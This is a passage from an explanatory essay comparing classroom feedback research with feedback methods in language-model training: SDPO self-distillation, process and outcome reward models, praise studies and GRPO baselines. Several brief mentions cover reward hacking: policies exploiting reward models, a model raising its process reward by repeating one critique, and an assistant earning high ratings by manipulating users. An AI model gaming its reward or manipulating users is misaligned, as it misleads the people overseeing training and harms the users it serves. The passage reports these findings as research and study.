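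Luo and colleagues tried this with the small model Qwen2.5-7B and comments from GPT-5-nano. Training on a fixed set of comments raised average accuracy on five maths tests from 27.0% to only 28.8%. They then added a second stage in which the model repeatedly wrote answers with a favourable comment in its context, received fresh comments on them and trained on those. Accuracy reached 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO using numerical scores from GPT-5-nano. The model had clearly learned to match its answers to the comments, since on one of the tests it scored 68.5% with a favourable comment in its context and 17.1% with a damning one.

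This tie shows that training can work without using a number as the reward, but not that the extra information in comments improves accuracy. In maths, much of what matters about an answer is whether it is right, and a score can convey that. The training also used numbers indirectly, because Luo and colleagues used the reviewer's scores to pick out the favourable comments. The wording of the comments affected accuracy. In a comparison with a simpler set-up, comments in the style of a professional reviewer led to 35.3% accuracy and comments in the style of an ordinary user to 32.8%. Comments about conciseness made the model's answers shorter and shorter, and training became unstable.

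### How SDPO turns an error message into an update

Hübotter and colleagues use written feedback in a different way, to work out a separate advantage for each token. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), has four steps:

1. The model writes an attempt. In one of their examples, the task is a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes `range(1, n + 1)`.
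2. The model's attempt gets feedback, here "Don't include n." In most of the coding experiments it is an error message or a failed unit test.
3. The procedure puts the question and the feedback in the context of the same model and computes the probabilities that it now gives to the tokens of the old attempt. In this role the model is called the self-teacher. It writes nothing new.
4. The update moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards the self-teacher's probabilities.

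If another attempt at the same question has passed, the self-teacher's context also includes that attempt as a sample solution. We can compare the advantages in the two methods directly:

GRPO: A = reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group

SDPO: A(token) = log [π(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / π(token | question, earlier tokens)]

Suppose the model gave "+ 1" a probability of 0.8 originally, but only 0.1 with the feedback in its context. Under the second formula, the advantage of "+ 1" is ln(0.1/0.8) = −2.1. If the probability of a closing bracket at the same place rises from 0.15 to 0.85, the bracket's advantage is ln(0.85/0.15) = +1.7, even though the model did not write a bracket there. If the feedback leaves a token's probability unchanged, its advantage is ln(1) = 0, so the token is neither rewarded nor penalised. GRPO would instead penalise every token in the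 attempt equally.

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 contest problems from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench v6. Its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy after a quarter as many attempts. In a shorter comparison of feedback types, accuracy reached 39.9% when models trained with only the error messages, 42.6% with only the sample solutions, and 48.3% with both.

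Another version of SDPO averaged the advantages over each attempt, so that every token in the attempt got the same advantage. This was meant to separate the effect of the feedback's content from that of its precision. The averaged version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO. Larger models gained more from SDPO than smaller ones, and with the very small Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. This is probably because SDPO depends on the model's ability to make sense of feedback in its context, which small models often lack.

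### What happened on new problems

The coding result has a serious weakness. Hübotter and colleagues held back half of each problem's unit tests during training, but they measured accuracy on the same problems. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, instead divided the problems into two halves, trained on one half and tested on the other. They ran each method four times for 200 steps on three models. Accuracy on the unseen problems changed by these percentage points:

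| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

Adhinarta and colleagues did reproduce SDPO's lead on the training problems after 80 steps, roughly the length of the original comparison. On Qwen3-8B, 200 steps of SDPO raised accuracy on those problems by 23.1 points on the unit tests used in training and by 18.4 points on the tests held back. The model had therefore learned to write programs that solved these problems, not just ones that passed particular tests. But this did not help it with other problems. It also wrote fewer distinct programs for each problem than a model trained with GRPO, which is consistent with memorisation. Even on the training problems, GRPO overtook SDPO on both Qwen models after about 160 steps.

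They found a similar pattern in science questions and in tool use, where a model has to call other software correctly. After training in one of five domains, Qwen3-8B scored about as well in that domain with SDPO as with GRPO, averaging 66.1% and 67.0%. But training on chemistry with SDPO lowered the average in the other four domains by 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 1.6. SDPO did similar damage after training on biology, physics or materials science, but not after training on tool use.

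Hübotter and colleagues had reported the opposite on tests of more general abilities, namely instruction-following, writing and knowledge. Their model averaged 43.5% before training, 42.4% after training with SDPO and 41.8% after training with GRPO. The difference between the methods is small, and the two studies used different tests, so SDPO may damage some abilities but not others.

Adhinarta and colleagues also estimated which change in the weights would most increase the reward on unseen coding problems. They compared the direction of each method's update with it, on a scale from 1 (the same direction) to −1 (the opposite direction). On Qwen3-8B, GRPO's update scored +0.12 and SDPO's −0.17. The extra information made SDPO's updates vary much less from run to run, but their direction did not help on new problems. On the two other models, SDPO's score was close to zero and below GRPO's.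 All these measurements come from the start of training, and the directions may change later.

SDPO may still be useful when the goal is to solve one particular problem. Hübotter and colleagues tested it on very hard coding questions, one at a time, updating the model after each failed attempt. This gave the same chance of finding a solution as repeated sampling with three times as many attempts. GRPO could not improve the model until an attempt passed.

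### What the self-teacher reads

A related method called on-policy self-distillation (OPSD) gives the self-teacher a worked solution to a maths problem. This is more information than an error message usually contains, but it can harm performance. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied OPSD to five thinking models, which write long passages of reasoning before they answer. All five became less accurate on competition maths. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, while the least affected model lost 0.8 percentage points. Giving the self-teacher only the final answer did less harm.

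To check that the solution was the cause, Kaur and colleagues trained the smallest model to match a larger one. The smallest model's accuracy rose to 39.2% when the larger model was given only the problem, and fell to 35.0% when the larger model was also given the solution.

They suggest that the solution makes expressions of doubt less likely. A model with the solution in its context has little use for words like "wait" or "maybe", so it gives them a low probability, and the update then makes them less likely in the student (the model without the solution). But the student has to work out the answer itself, which requires noticing mistakes and backtracking. The trained models did write fewer expressions of doubt. Accuracy fell mainly when the models had room for long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they did as well as before or better.

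A self-teacher with the solution may also fail to recognise where the student went wrong, even if the solution helps it reach the right answer. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested this with three sizes of Qwen3. On problems that the 8B model had failed in twelve attempts, its accuracy on new attempts was 0% without the solution and 58.6% with it. When the model had to continue an attempt that already contained an error, the solution raised its success rate from 63.0% to 88.5%. But when asked whether an unfinished attempt was correct so far, the models flagged only 13.0–25.5% of the faulty ones, even with the solution in their context.

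Many of OPSD's reported gains have little to do with the solution. Users can switch Qwen3's long reasoning passages, called thinking, on or off. The original OPSD experiments had thinking on for the self-teacher and off for the student, so the student could improve just by learning to reason at greater length. Adhinarta and colleagues tested this by giving the self-teacher the solution to a different problem, or no solution. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B started at 19.3% on competition maths. It reached 33.1% after training with the right solutions, 33.2% with solutions to other problems and 44.6% with none. When the self-teacher also had thinking off, all three versions stayed at about 20%. Qiu and Agarwal likewise found that, with thinking off, models trained without solutions were more accurate than those trained with them, by 15.2 points for the 4B model and 8.6 points for the 8B model.

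### Feedback that fits the mistake

Less complete information may work better. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation in maths, Robert and Qader (2026) propose that a teacher's extra information helps only if the student could reconstruct it from what it has at test time. They take the idea from robotics, where researchers trained a driving program that had the exact layout of the road, then trained a second program, which had only a camera, to imitate it. This worked because the camera images contained enough information to recover the layout. A maths question does not show its answer in that way, so a student that imitates a self-teacher that has the answer may learn to skip the reasoning it needs.

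The review describes an experiment by Kara and Ersoy that supports this idea. They had a critic model copy the correct steps of each attempt word for word and rewrite only the faulty ones, in the student's own style. Self-distillation with these critiques beat self-distillation with full solutions by 5.27 points and beat GRPO by 16.11 points. The full solution changed the self-teacher's probabilities throughout the attempt, even where the student was right, while the critique changed them mainly at the mistakes.

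Another experiment in the review, by Yu and colleagues, compared several kinds of help for a strong model teaching a weaker one. The weaker model scored 71.3% on a test of general knowledge when the strong model had hints for each step, 63.0% when it had no extra information and 59.5% when it had the final answer.

These results are promising but need a stricter test. Kara and Ersoy's method requires a separate critic model, so some of the gain may come from the critic's ability. Their figures also imply that training with full solutions beat GRPO by nearly 11 points, which is hard to reconcile with the later findings on OPSD. Robert and Qader recommend testing self-distillation against irrelevant or missing information, but they report no such control for the critiques. In their August 2026 review, they also count SDPO's 48.8% as evidence that error messages help, but two months later Adhinarta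 and colleagues showed that this gain did not extend to new problems.

In both classrooms and model training, a message that identifies the mistake contains more usable information than a mark does. But the results on new problems differed. Butler's pupils did better on a new set of puzzles after receiving comments on an earlier set. SDPO used error messages and sample solutions from one set of problems, and the models did no better on new ones.

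This is probably because SDPO trains the model to reproduce whatever changes the feedback causes in its probabilities, including changes that suit only the current problem. GRPO uses much less information, but it reinforces whatever passed the test, and it improved all three models on unseen problems. So the fact that explanations help students more than marks do is no reason to expect SDPO to beat GRPO.

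The classroom ranking fits better when the model only has to read the feedback. Before any training, Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the coding problems unaided and 32.5% with error messages in its context. When Hübotter and colleagues added the model's own earlier solutions, where it had any, it solved 42.5%. Some of that last gain may come from copying those solutions.

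## Marking the answer or marking the working

Maths teachers often ask pupils to show their working, so that a pupil with a wrong answer can still earn marks for correct steps. AI developers face a similar choice between rewarding only a model's final answer and scoring each step. Education researchers speak well of "process" feedback, but the word means something different in AI, so their findings don't necessarily support scoring a model's steps.

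### Four levels of feedback

In their review, Hattie and Timperley sort feedback by what it is about. Suppose the homework is to solve 3(x − 2) = 12. A pupil writes 3x − 2 = 12 and gets x = 14/3, when the answer is 6. A teacher could respond at four levels:

| Level | Subject of the feedback | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | How well the pupil did this task | "This is wrong. The answer is 6." |
| Process | The strategy that such tasks need | "When you remove brackets, multiply everything inside them." |
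| Self-regulation | How the pupil monitors their own work | "You know how to test a solution. Put your x back into the equation before you move on." |
| Self | The pupil as a person | "Never mind, you're a clever girl." |

A pupil who follows the advice on self-regulation will calculate 3(14/3 − 2) = 8, see that the result should be 12, and find the mistake without the teacher.

Hattie and Timperley consider feedback about the self the least effective. They think feedback on process and self-regulation helps deep understanding most, and that feedback on the task works well only if it leads students to better strategies, which it rarely does. In a 1998 study by Thompson that they cite, students improved on the questions that had received feedback but not on others. In another, by Simmons and Cope, students used the programming language Logo to rotate a "turtle" on a screen. Very specific feedback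 on every attempt kept them from working out how rotation behaved, and they developed better strategies when they got less of it. The review also cites Earley and colleagues, who concluded in 1990 that process feedback shapes people's strategies far more efficiently than feedback on outcomes.

The four levels are useful for describing feedback, but this evidence for ranking them is weak, and their order is still mostly a hypothesis. The review gives no average effect for process or self-regulation feedback, while three meta-analyses it cites found large effects, from 0.74 to 1.13, for corrective feedback, which belongs to the task level. For the self level, it cites effects of 0.12 and 0.09 for praise, but its table describes the 0.09 as praise about the task. Wisniewski and colleagues did not test the ranking either, because their high-information category combined corrections with advice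 on how to work.

### How a model grades steps

In outcome supervision, a model's reward depends only on its final answer. In process supervision, a grader scores each step that leads to the answer. The grader is usually a process reward model (PRM), which developers train on examples of right and wrong steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists three common sources of these examples: people, repeated attempts by a model, and automated judges.

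For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to maths problems. They rated each step positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project they stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards one method. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

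Using repeated attempts to score each step takes fewer resources. *MM-PRM* (2025) explains that a model can finish the same partial solution many times, and the share of attempts that reach the right answer serves as the step's score. If six of eight attempts succeed after step 2 but only one of eight after step 3, step 3 is probably wrong. However, the score measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that point, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. A strong model may correct an earlier mistake and still reach the right answer, and a correct step may lead to a calculation that the model usually gets wrong.

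A trained PRM estimates the probability that each step of a new solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, but if one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.95⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.08.

Developers can use such a score to choose among finished solutions or as a reward in training. Another option, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as a formula, is to add up a separate reward for every step:

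R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

If every correct step earns a point, a model can earn more points by splitting its work into more steps. Another option is to apply each step's score only to the tokens in that step.

### Two solutions, scored both ways

Suppose 20 pupils visit a museum. Tickets cost £5 each with 25% off for groups, the coach costs £65, and the pupils share the total equally. The correct answer is £7 each. Solution A contains a subtraction error in step 3. Solution B reaches the right answer by using a false rule in step 2.

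Suppose also that the model gets any one step right 90% of the time, so about 60% of its five-step solutions are right (0.9⁵ = 0.59). With outcome scoring, a right answer has an advantage of about 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 and a wrong one about 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. Process scoring gives each step its own advantage, which is 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 for a correct step and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 for the first wrong one. Later steps get 0 because the grader stops at the first error.

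| Step | Solution A | Outcome | Process | Solution B | Outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 × 5 = 100 | −0.6 | +0.1 | 20 × 5 = 100 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 25% of 100 is 25 | −0.6 | +0.1 | "25% off" means £25 off | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 100 − 25 = 85 | −0.6 | −0.9 | 100 − 25 = 75 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 85 + 65 = 150 | −0.6 | 0 | 75 + 65 = 140 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 150 ÷ 20 = 7.50 | −0.6 | 0 | 140 ÷ 20 = 7 | +0.4 | 0 |

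Outcome scoring penalises the correct opening of solution A as much as the mistake. Successful attempts with the same opening can offset this penalty, as in the 17 × 24 example. Working out which parts of an attempt deserve its reward is called credit assignment.

More attempts at this question will not correct the false rule in solution B. The rule gives the right answer whenever the full price is £100, so outcome scoring reinforces it every time. A question about 30 pupils would reveal the error, since the rule gives £125 instead of £112.50. Process scoring can penalise the rule straight away, but only if the grader notices the faulty reasoning behind a correct answer.

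### The early experiments

Models do produce solutions like B. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. The model was asked how many face masks someone uses in two days if they go out three times a day and change masks twice each time. It correctly answered 12, but its working included "there are 2 days in a day".

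Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested several training methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often human raters found a mistake in the working when the answer was right. For each method, they generated 96 solutions per problem and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained only to predict whether the final answer is right.

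| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Models that imitated worked solutions produced better working than models reinforced on their answers, and got about the same number of answers wrong. But imitation is different from step marking, and the closest test of step marking is the comparison between the PRM and the ORM, where the difference was small. When Uesato and colleagues used the two reward models for reinforcement learning, the ORM led to slightly fewer wrong answers (12.7%, against 12.9% with the PRM).

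The ORM had apparently learned to judge steps without being trained on step labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer, and warned that this may not hold outside maths.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. A model based on GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and a reward model picked one. The PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems and beat both an ORM and a majority vote however many solutions it chose from. On questions from recent school exams and competitions, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

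The PRM and the ORM had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. Process supervision won again, although the large PRM supplied the labels instead of people. They argue that step labels matter most on hard problems, because nearly every attempt at a hard problem contains an error, so knowing that an attempt failed gives little information about what went wrong. They also think the near tie in the DeepMind study happened because that study had few step labels.

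But Lightman and colleagues never used the PRM's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. They showed that step labels produce a better grader, but not that training a model with that grader makes it better at solving problems.

### Why developers chose outcomes

The best-known reasoning models that followed relied mainly on outcomes. The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, a first version of its reasoning model, only for a correct final answer and the required format (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, Zhang (2026) names OpenAI's o1 as another model that learned long reasoning from outcome rewards.

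DeepSeek avoided both kinds of reward model for reasoning tasks because it had found that the policy learns to exploit them in long training runs, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. It also suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would stop the model from finding better methods. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, adds that DeepSeek had tried PRMs early on. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

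Scale was probably another reason. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 training steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. That is about 70 times the number of solutions that people labelled for Lightman and colleagues, so a model would have had to do nearly all the step marking. Averaging over that many attempts can also largely separate good steps from bad ones.

R1-Zero also learned to stop, write "wait" and reconsider. Outcome scoring gives full reward to an attempt that makes a false start but still reaches the right answer. If a PRM gives the false start 0.1 and the step scores are multiplied, the total cannot exceed 0.1, however good the later steps are.

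A PRM may also add little once a model reasons well. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) tested R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on three benchmarks and found that choosing among their answers with a separate PRM was no better than a majority vote. When QwQ-32B graded its own 16 attempts, its accuracy was 3 to 7 points higher than with the separate PRM. But *VersaPRM* (2025), which trained a PRM on many subjects, reports a slight gain for R1 on law questions.

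### Process rewards in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since greatly reduced the labelling needed to train a step grader. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to mark every step of a solution and then say whether the final answer is right. The reward depends only on that final verdict, but checking the steps helps the model reach it, so the step marks improve too. Trained on just 3,200 solutions with no step labels, a small model scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in maths solutions, and beat every other trained process reward model in the comparison. This supports the DeepMind finding that a grader can learn about steps from outcomes.

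Another method, PRIME, derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model as the policy changes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also describes a compromise for programming that rewards good reasoning only if the final program is correct. Self-distillation assigns credit at a finer level, to each token.

PRMs still work badly on unfamiliar material. *PRO-Step* (2026) tested them on questions that a model answers from retrieved documents. A maths PRM and a general one often gave high scores to steps that sounded logical but had no basis in the documents. Picking the top-scoring answer from a larger pool made the results worse, since a larger pool contains more mistakes that look convincing.

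Step scores can also mislead when they are used to choose which unfinished solutions to keep. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) studied models that build up a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Guiding the writing with a PRM gave 65.2% accuracy, while using an ORM to choose among eight finished answers gave 75.1%. This was partly because keeping only the top-scoring partial text damaged the pool of candidates. Uesato and colleagues had found a smaller effect of this kind, with 1–2% more wrong answers when they selected after every step. In the 2026 study, the PRM that scored texts at different stages of completion was also poor at choosing among finished answers. On the same sets of answers to grade-school problems, it trailed the ORM by 32.3 points in one comparison and 17.4 in another, while a PRM that scored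 only finished answers matched the ORM.

A process reward model (PRM) also gives a model another grader to exploit. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model raised its process reward by repeating the same critique while its outcome reward fell. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore replaces the learned grader with programs that check each step, which is possible only where a program can define a valid step.

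Uesato and colleagues suggested using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete check exists, and process feedback elsewhere, which still seems sensible. In maths, bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. But an assistant might earn high satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users, so we can't tell much from the ratings about how it earned them.

### Three meanings of "process"

A teacher who ticks or crosses every line of working is giving what Hattie and Timperley call task feedback, applied to smaller tasks. What they call process feedback is advice on method, such as how to remove brackets. Process praise credits a pupil's effort or choice of strategy, as in "You kept trying different methods", and a pupil can earn it with a wrong answer. A process reward model (PRM) estimates whether each step is correct, without giving advice or rewarding effort.

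Evidence for one of these is therefore not evidence for the others. The finding that advice on strategy helps pupils does not show that developers should reward steps, nor does the success of PRMs in choosing maths solutions show that teachers should mark every line. In fact, Hattie and Timperley warn that detailed marking of small points can distract pupils from the strategy they need. That warning depends on pupils' limited attention, so it does not apply to weight updates.

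Both fields share the problem of credit assignment. A single mark on a piece of work leaves the learner to guess which part earned it, which is harder when the work is longer. R1 writes about 23,000 tokens for an average AIME problem. Zhang cites a set-up in which coding agents averaged 64 rounds of action and about 131,000 tokens per task, so one wrong command near the start could lead to dozens of sensible ones receiving the same penalty.

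Step marks reduce the guessing but add errors. In the DeepMind study, the 19.8% rate of faulty working would have been 7.9% if both raters had to see a mistake for it to count, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. Small error rates also add up over a long solution. A teacher or PRM that judges each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, will find fault with 64% of flawless twenty-step solutions.

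## Praise, criticism and punishment

The praise or criticism that teachers often add to a mark does little for learning on average. In the reviews that Hattie and Timperley compiled, praise had a mean effect of 0.14 and punishment 0.20. They suggest praise is weak because it gives pupils little information about the task. The figures they take from Kluger and DeNisi also suggest that people gain more from hearing that an answer is right (0.43) than from hearing that it is wrong (0.25). Comments designed to discourage people made them do worse (−0.14).

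Rewards and penalties in model training resemble praise and punishment, but they don't include words, and much of the research on children is about the words used.

### Praising intelligence and praising effort

Mueller and Dweck (1998), in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, describe six studies of American fifth-graders. The first had 128 children, whom the experimenters saw one at a time:

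1. The child spent four minutes on ten puzzles that involve completing a pattern.
2. The experimenter announced a very good result, with at least 80% of the attempted answers right, whatever the true score. Then 41 children heard "You must be smart at these problems", 41 heard "You must have worked hard at these problems", and 46 heard nothing more.
3. The child chose what kind of problems to do later, either ones that would make them look good or ones that would teach them a lot.
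4. The child tried ten much harder puzzles and heard that the result was "a lot worse".
5. The child answered questions about the experience and then did ten more puzzles, about as hard as the first set.

| Result | Praised for intelligence | Praised for effort | No further praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose problems that would make them look good | 67% | 8% | about half |
| Wanted to take the problems home (1 to 6) | 3.25 | 4.53 | 4.30 |
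| Enjoyed the problems (1 to 6) | 4.11 | 4.89 | 4.52 |
| Change in score from first to last set | −0.92 | +1.21 | +0.13 |

Mueller and Dweck think children use praise to interpret their results. A child who hears that a high score shows intelligence may conclude that a low score shows a lack of it, so each new puzzle threatens the child's view of themselves. Effort can change from day to day, so a child praised for effort can take a failure as a reason to try harder. The children's explanations fit this account. When they divided the blame for the bad result among several causes, those praised for intelligence gave low ability 16.5 of the 36 available points, and those praised for effort gave it 9.8. *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation Revisited* (Corpus and Good, 2020) adds that part of the problem is the general form of remarks like "You are good at math".

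The harm appeared only after failure. In the second study, 51 children answered the questions straight after succeeding. The three groups did not differ reliably in enjoyment, persistence or expectations, but they already differed in their choice of problems, by 69% to 12%. This fits Kluger and DeNisi's view that feedback does harm when it draws attention to the self.

The effect on scores is suspiciously large. The two praised groups' improvement differed by 2.1 puzzles, about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the first scores. That is far more than most school feedback achieves, and it came from one sentence spoken by a stranger. The study also could not show whether praising effort is better than just telling children their score, because even the comparison group heard that it had done very well.

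Xing, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Ability and Effort Praise on Children's Failure Attribution*, studied 103 fifth-graders in Beijing, some of whom were told only how many problems they had got right. Scores rose by 1.13 points in that group, by 1.03 after praise for effort and by 0.11 after praise for ability. Praise for effort therefore raised scores no more than plain information did, and the children who received it had more test anxiety (3.37, against 2.48 with no praise). The children praised for ability also spent less time on the last set of problems.

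This result supports the original finding less strongly than it appears to. The children praised for ability started 0.71 points ahead of those praised for effort and finished 0.22 points behind, so about three quarters of the difference in improvement comes from a gap that existed before any praise. This problem affects the comparison with the unpraised group less, because the children praised for ability started 0.28 points ahead of that group and finished 0.74 points behind. Some of the children also already knew this type of puzzle from maths-competition classes.

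With younger children too, it seems best to avoid praising traits. In *High fives motivate*, Morris and Zentall (2014) praised 95 five- and six-year-olds in different ways and then let them fail. Like praise for effort, praise that named no cause, such as a cheer or a thumbs up, led to more persistence than praise for a trait.

Dweck sums up this research in ASCD's *The Perils and Promises of Praise* by saying that praise for intelligence gives pupils "a short burst of pride" and then many harmful consequences. The wider theory is that pupils do better with a growth mindset, the belief that ability can improve, but the size of that effect is disputed. A 2018 meta-analysis by Sisk and colleagues found a mean effect of only 0.08 for programmes that teach this belief. Macnamara and Burgoyne (2023) found 0.05 and attributed the apparent benefit largely to weak study designs and bias. Defenders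 point to a large American trial by Yeager and colleagues (2019), in which a short and very cheap online course raised lower-achieving students' grades slightly, by about 0.1 on a four-point scale.

These programmes teach pupils about ability rather than praising them after a puzzle, so they don't directly test the 1998 result. Li and Bates (2019) ran near-copies of the original experiment with 624 children in China and found no support for an effect of mindset on how children respond to a challenge. Praising intelligence may well do some harm after a failure, but probably much less than the 1998 study suggests.

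Praise can also be too strong. In an experiment by the psychologist Eddie Brummelman and colleagues (2014), children copied a painting and then were told their drawing was "beautiful", were told it was "incredibly beautiful", or got no praise. After the inflated praise, children with low self-esteem tended to choose easier pictures to copy next, while children with high self-esteem chose harder ones. The researchers suggest that inflated praise sets a standard that insecure children fear they cannot meet again. Yet adults in their studies gave inflated praise more often to children with low self-esteem.

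### Why the sign of a reward means nothing by itself

A pupil who hears "well done" for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one has a different experience from a pupil who hears nothing for a right answer and a scolding for a wrong one. In GRPO, the two schemes produce the same update. Take the four attempts at 17 × 24, of which only the first was right:

| Scheme | Rewards | Mean | Advantages |
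|---|---|---|---|
| "Praise" | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| "Punishment" | 0, −1, −1, −1 | −0.75 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |

Under the second scheme, the right attempt gets 0, which is 0.75 above the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't create a difference between the schemes, because subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the standard deviation at 0.43.

Developers also cannot make GRPO praise more than it punishes by changing the reward values. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the advantages for rewards of 0 and 1: if a share *p* of the attempts succeed, each success gets 1 − *p* and each failure gets −*p*. With *p* = 0.25, one success at +0.75 balances three failures at −0.25. As the model improves, failures become rarer and the penalty for each one grows, reaching −0.9 at a success rate of 90%.

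Some training methods use the raw reward without subtracting a group mean. Even then, adding a constant to every reward does not change the expected update. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives a short proof, which goes back to Ronald Williams in 1992. Subtracting a constant *b* from every reward changes the expected update by −*b* times the average of ∇ log π(*a*) over all the answers *a* that the model could give. That average is zero:

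Σ_a π(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σ_a π(a) · ∇π(a)/π(a) = Σ_a ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ_a π(a) = ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because the gradient of log π(*a*) is the gradient of π(*a*) divided by π(*a*), so π(*a*) cancels. The last step follows because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are. So if a procedure gives every answer the same reward, the pushes on the weights cancel out on average.

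The baseline does affect how much the updates vary between attempts, so a well-chosen one makes learning steadier. The proof also requires that the baseline not depend on the attempt itself. GRPO's group mean breaks this rule slightly, because it includes the attempt's own reward. In a group of four, this shrinks the average update by a quarter but leaves its direction unchanged.

A more important exception is that the terms cancel only if the attempts come from the model in training. Developers sometimes reuse attempts from an older version or another model, which is called off-policy training. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline then makes the model more like whatever produced the attempts. If the baseline is below every reward, the model learns to imitate all the attempts, but the bad ones less strongly than the good ones. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy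 Gradient* (2026) also finds that the baseline affects what the model learns from such data. A lower baseline gives more weight to successes and less to suppressing failures, which are less useful to learn from when a different model made them.

### How rewards and penalties affect variety

Even with fresh attempts, rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones are equivalent only on average. Suppose a model can start a solution in four ways, of which A and B lead to the right answer and C and D do not. This table shows the push on each option's raw score, leaving out the step size:

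| Start | Probability | After a reward of 1 for A | After a reward of −1 for C | Average push, either scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| B (right) | 0.30 | −0.30 | +0.30 | +0.06 |
| C (wrong) | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.85 | −0.12 |
| D (wrong) | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.04 |

Rewarding A lowers the probability of every other answer, including B, which also works. Penalising C raises the probabilities of the other three in proportion to their current values, so A and B gain most, and D gains a little although it is wrong. Averaged over all the attempts the model might make, rewarding A and B with 1 has the same effect as penalising C and D with −1, as the proof requires. In practice, though, training uses only a handful of attempts per problem. If the model happens to try A several times and never tries B, rewards can start to push B's probability towards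 zero.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the two halves of the update separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 maths problems with eight attempts at each. One version learned only from right attempts, with a reward of +1, and another only from wrong ones, with a reward of −1. They then measured the share of problems that each version solved at least once in a given number of attempts:

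| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with rewards for right attempts cut to 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

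The model that never received a reward for a right answer improved almost as much on the first attempt as the one trained with GRPO, and its attempts stayed varied. The model that learned only from right attempts became more accurate on the first attempt but, given 256 attempts, solved fewer problems than before training. Its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over different tokens, fell quickly. The AIME differences are less impressive than they look because the competition has only 30 problems, so scores of 53.3% and 43.3% mean 16 and 13 problems solved.

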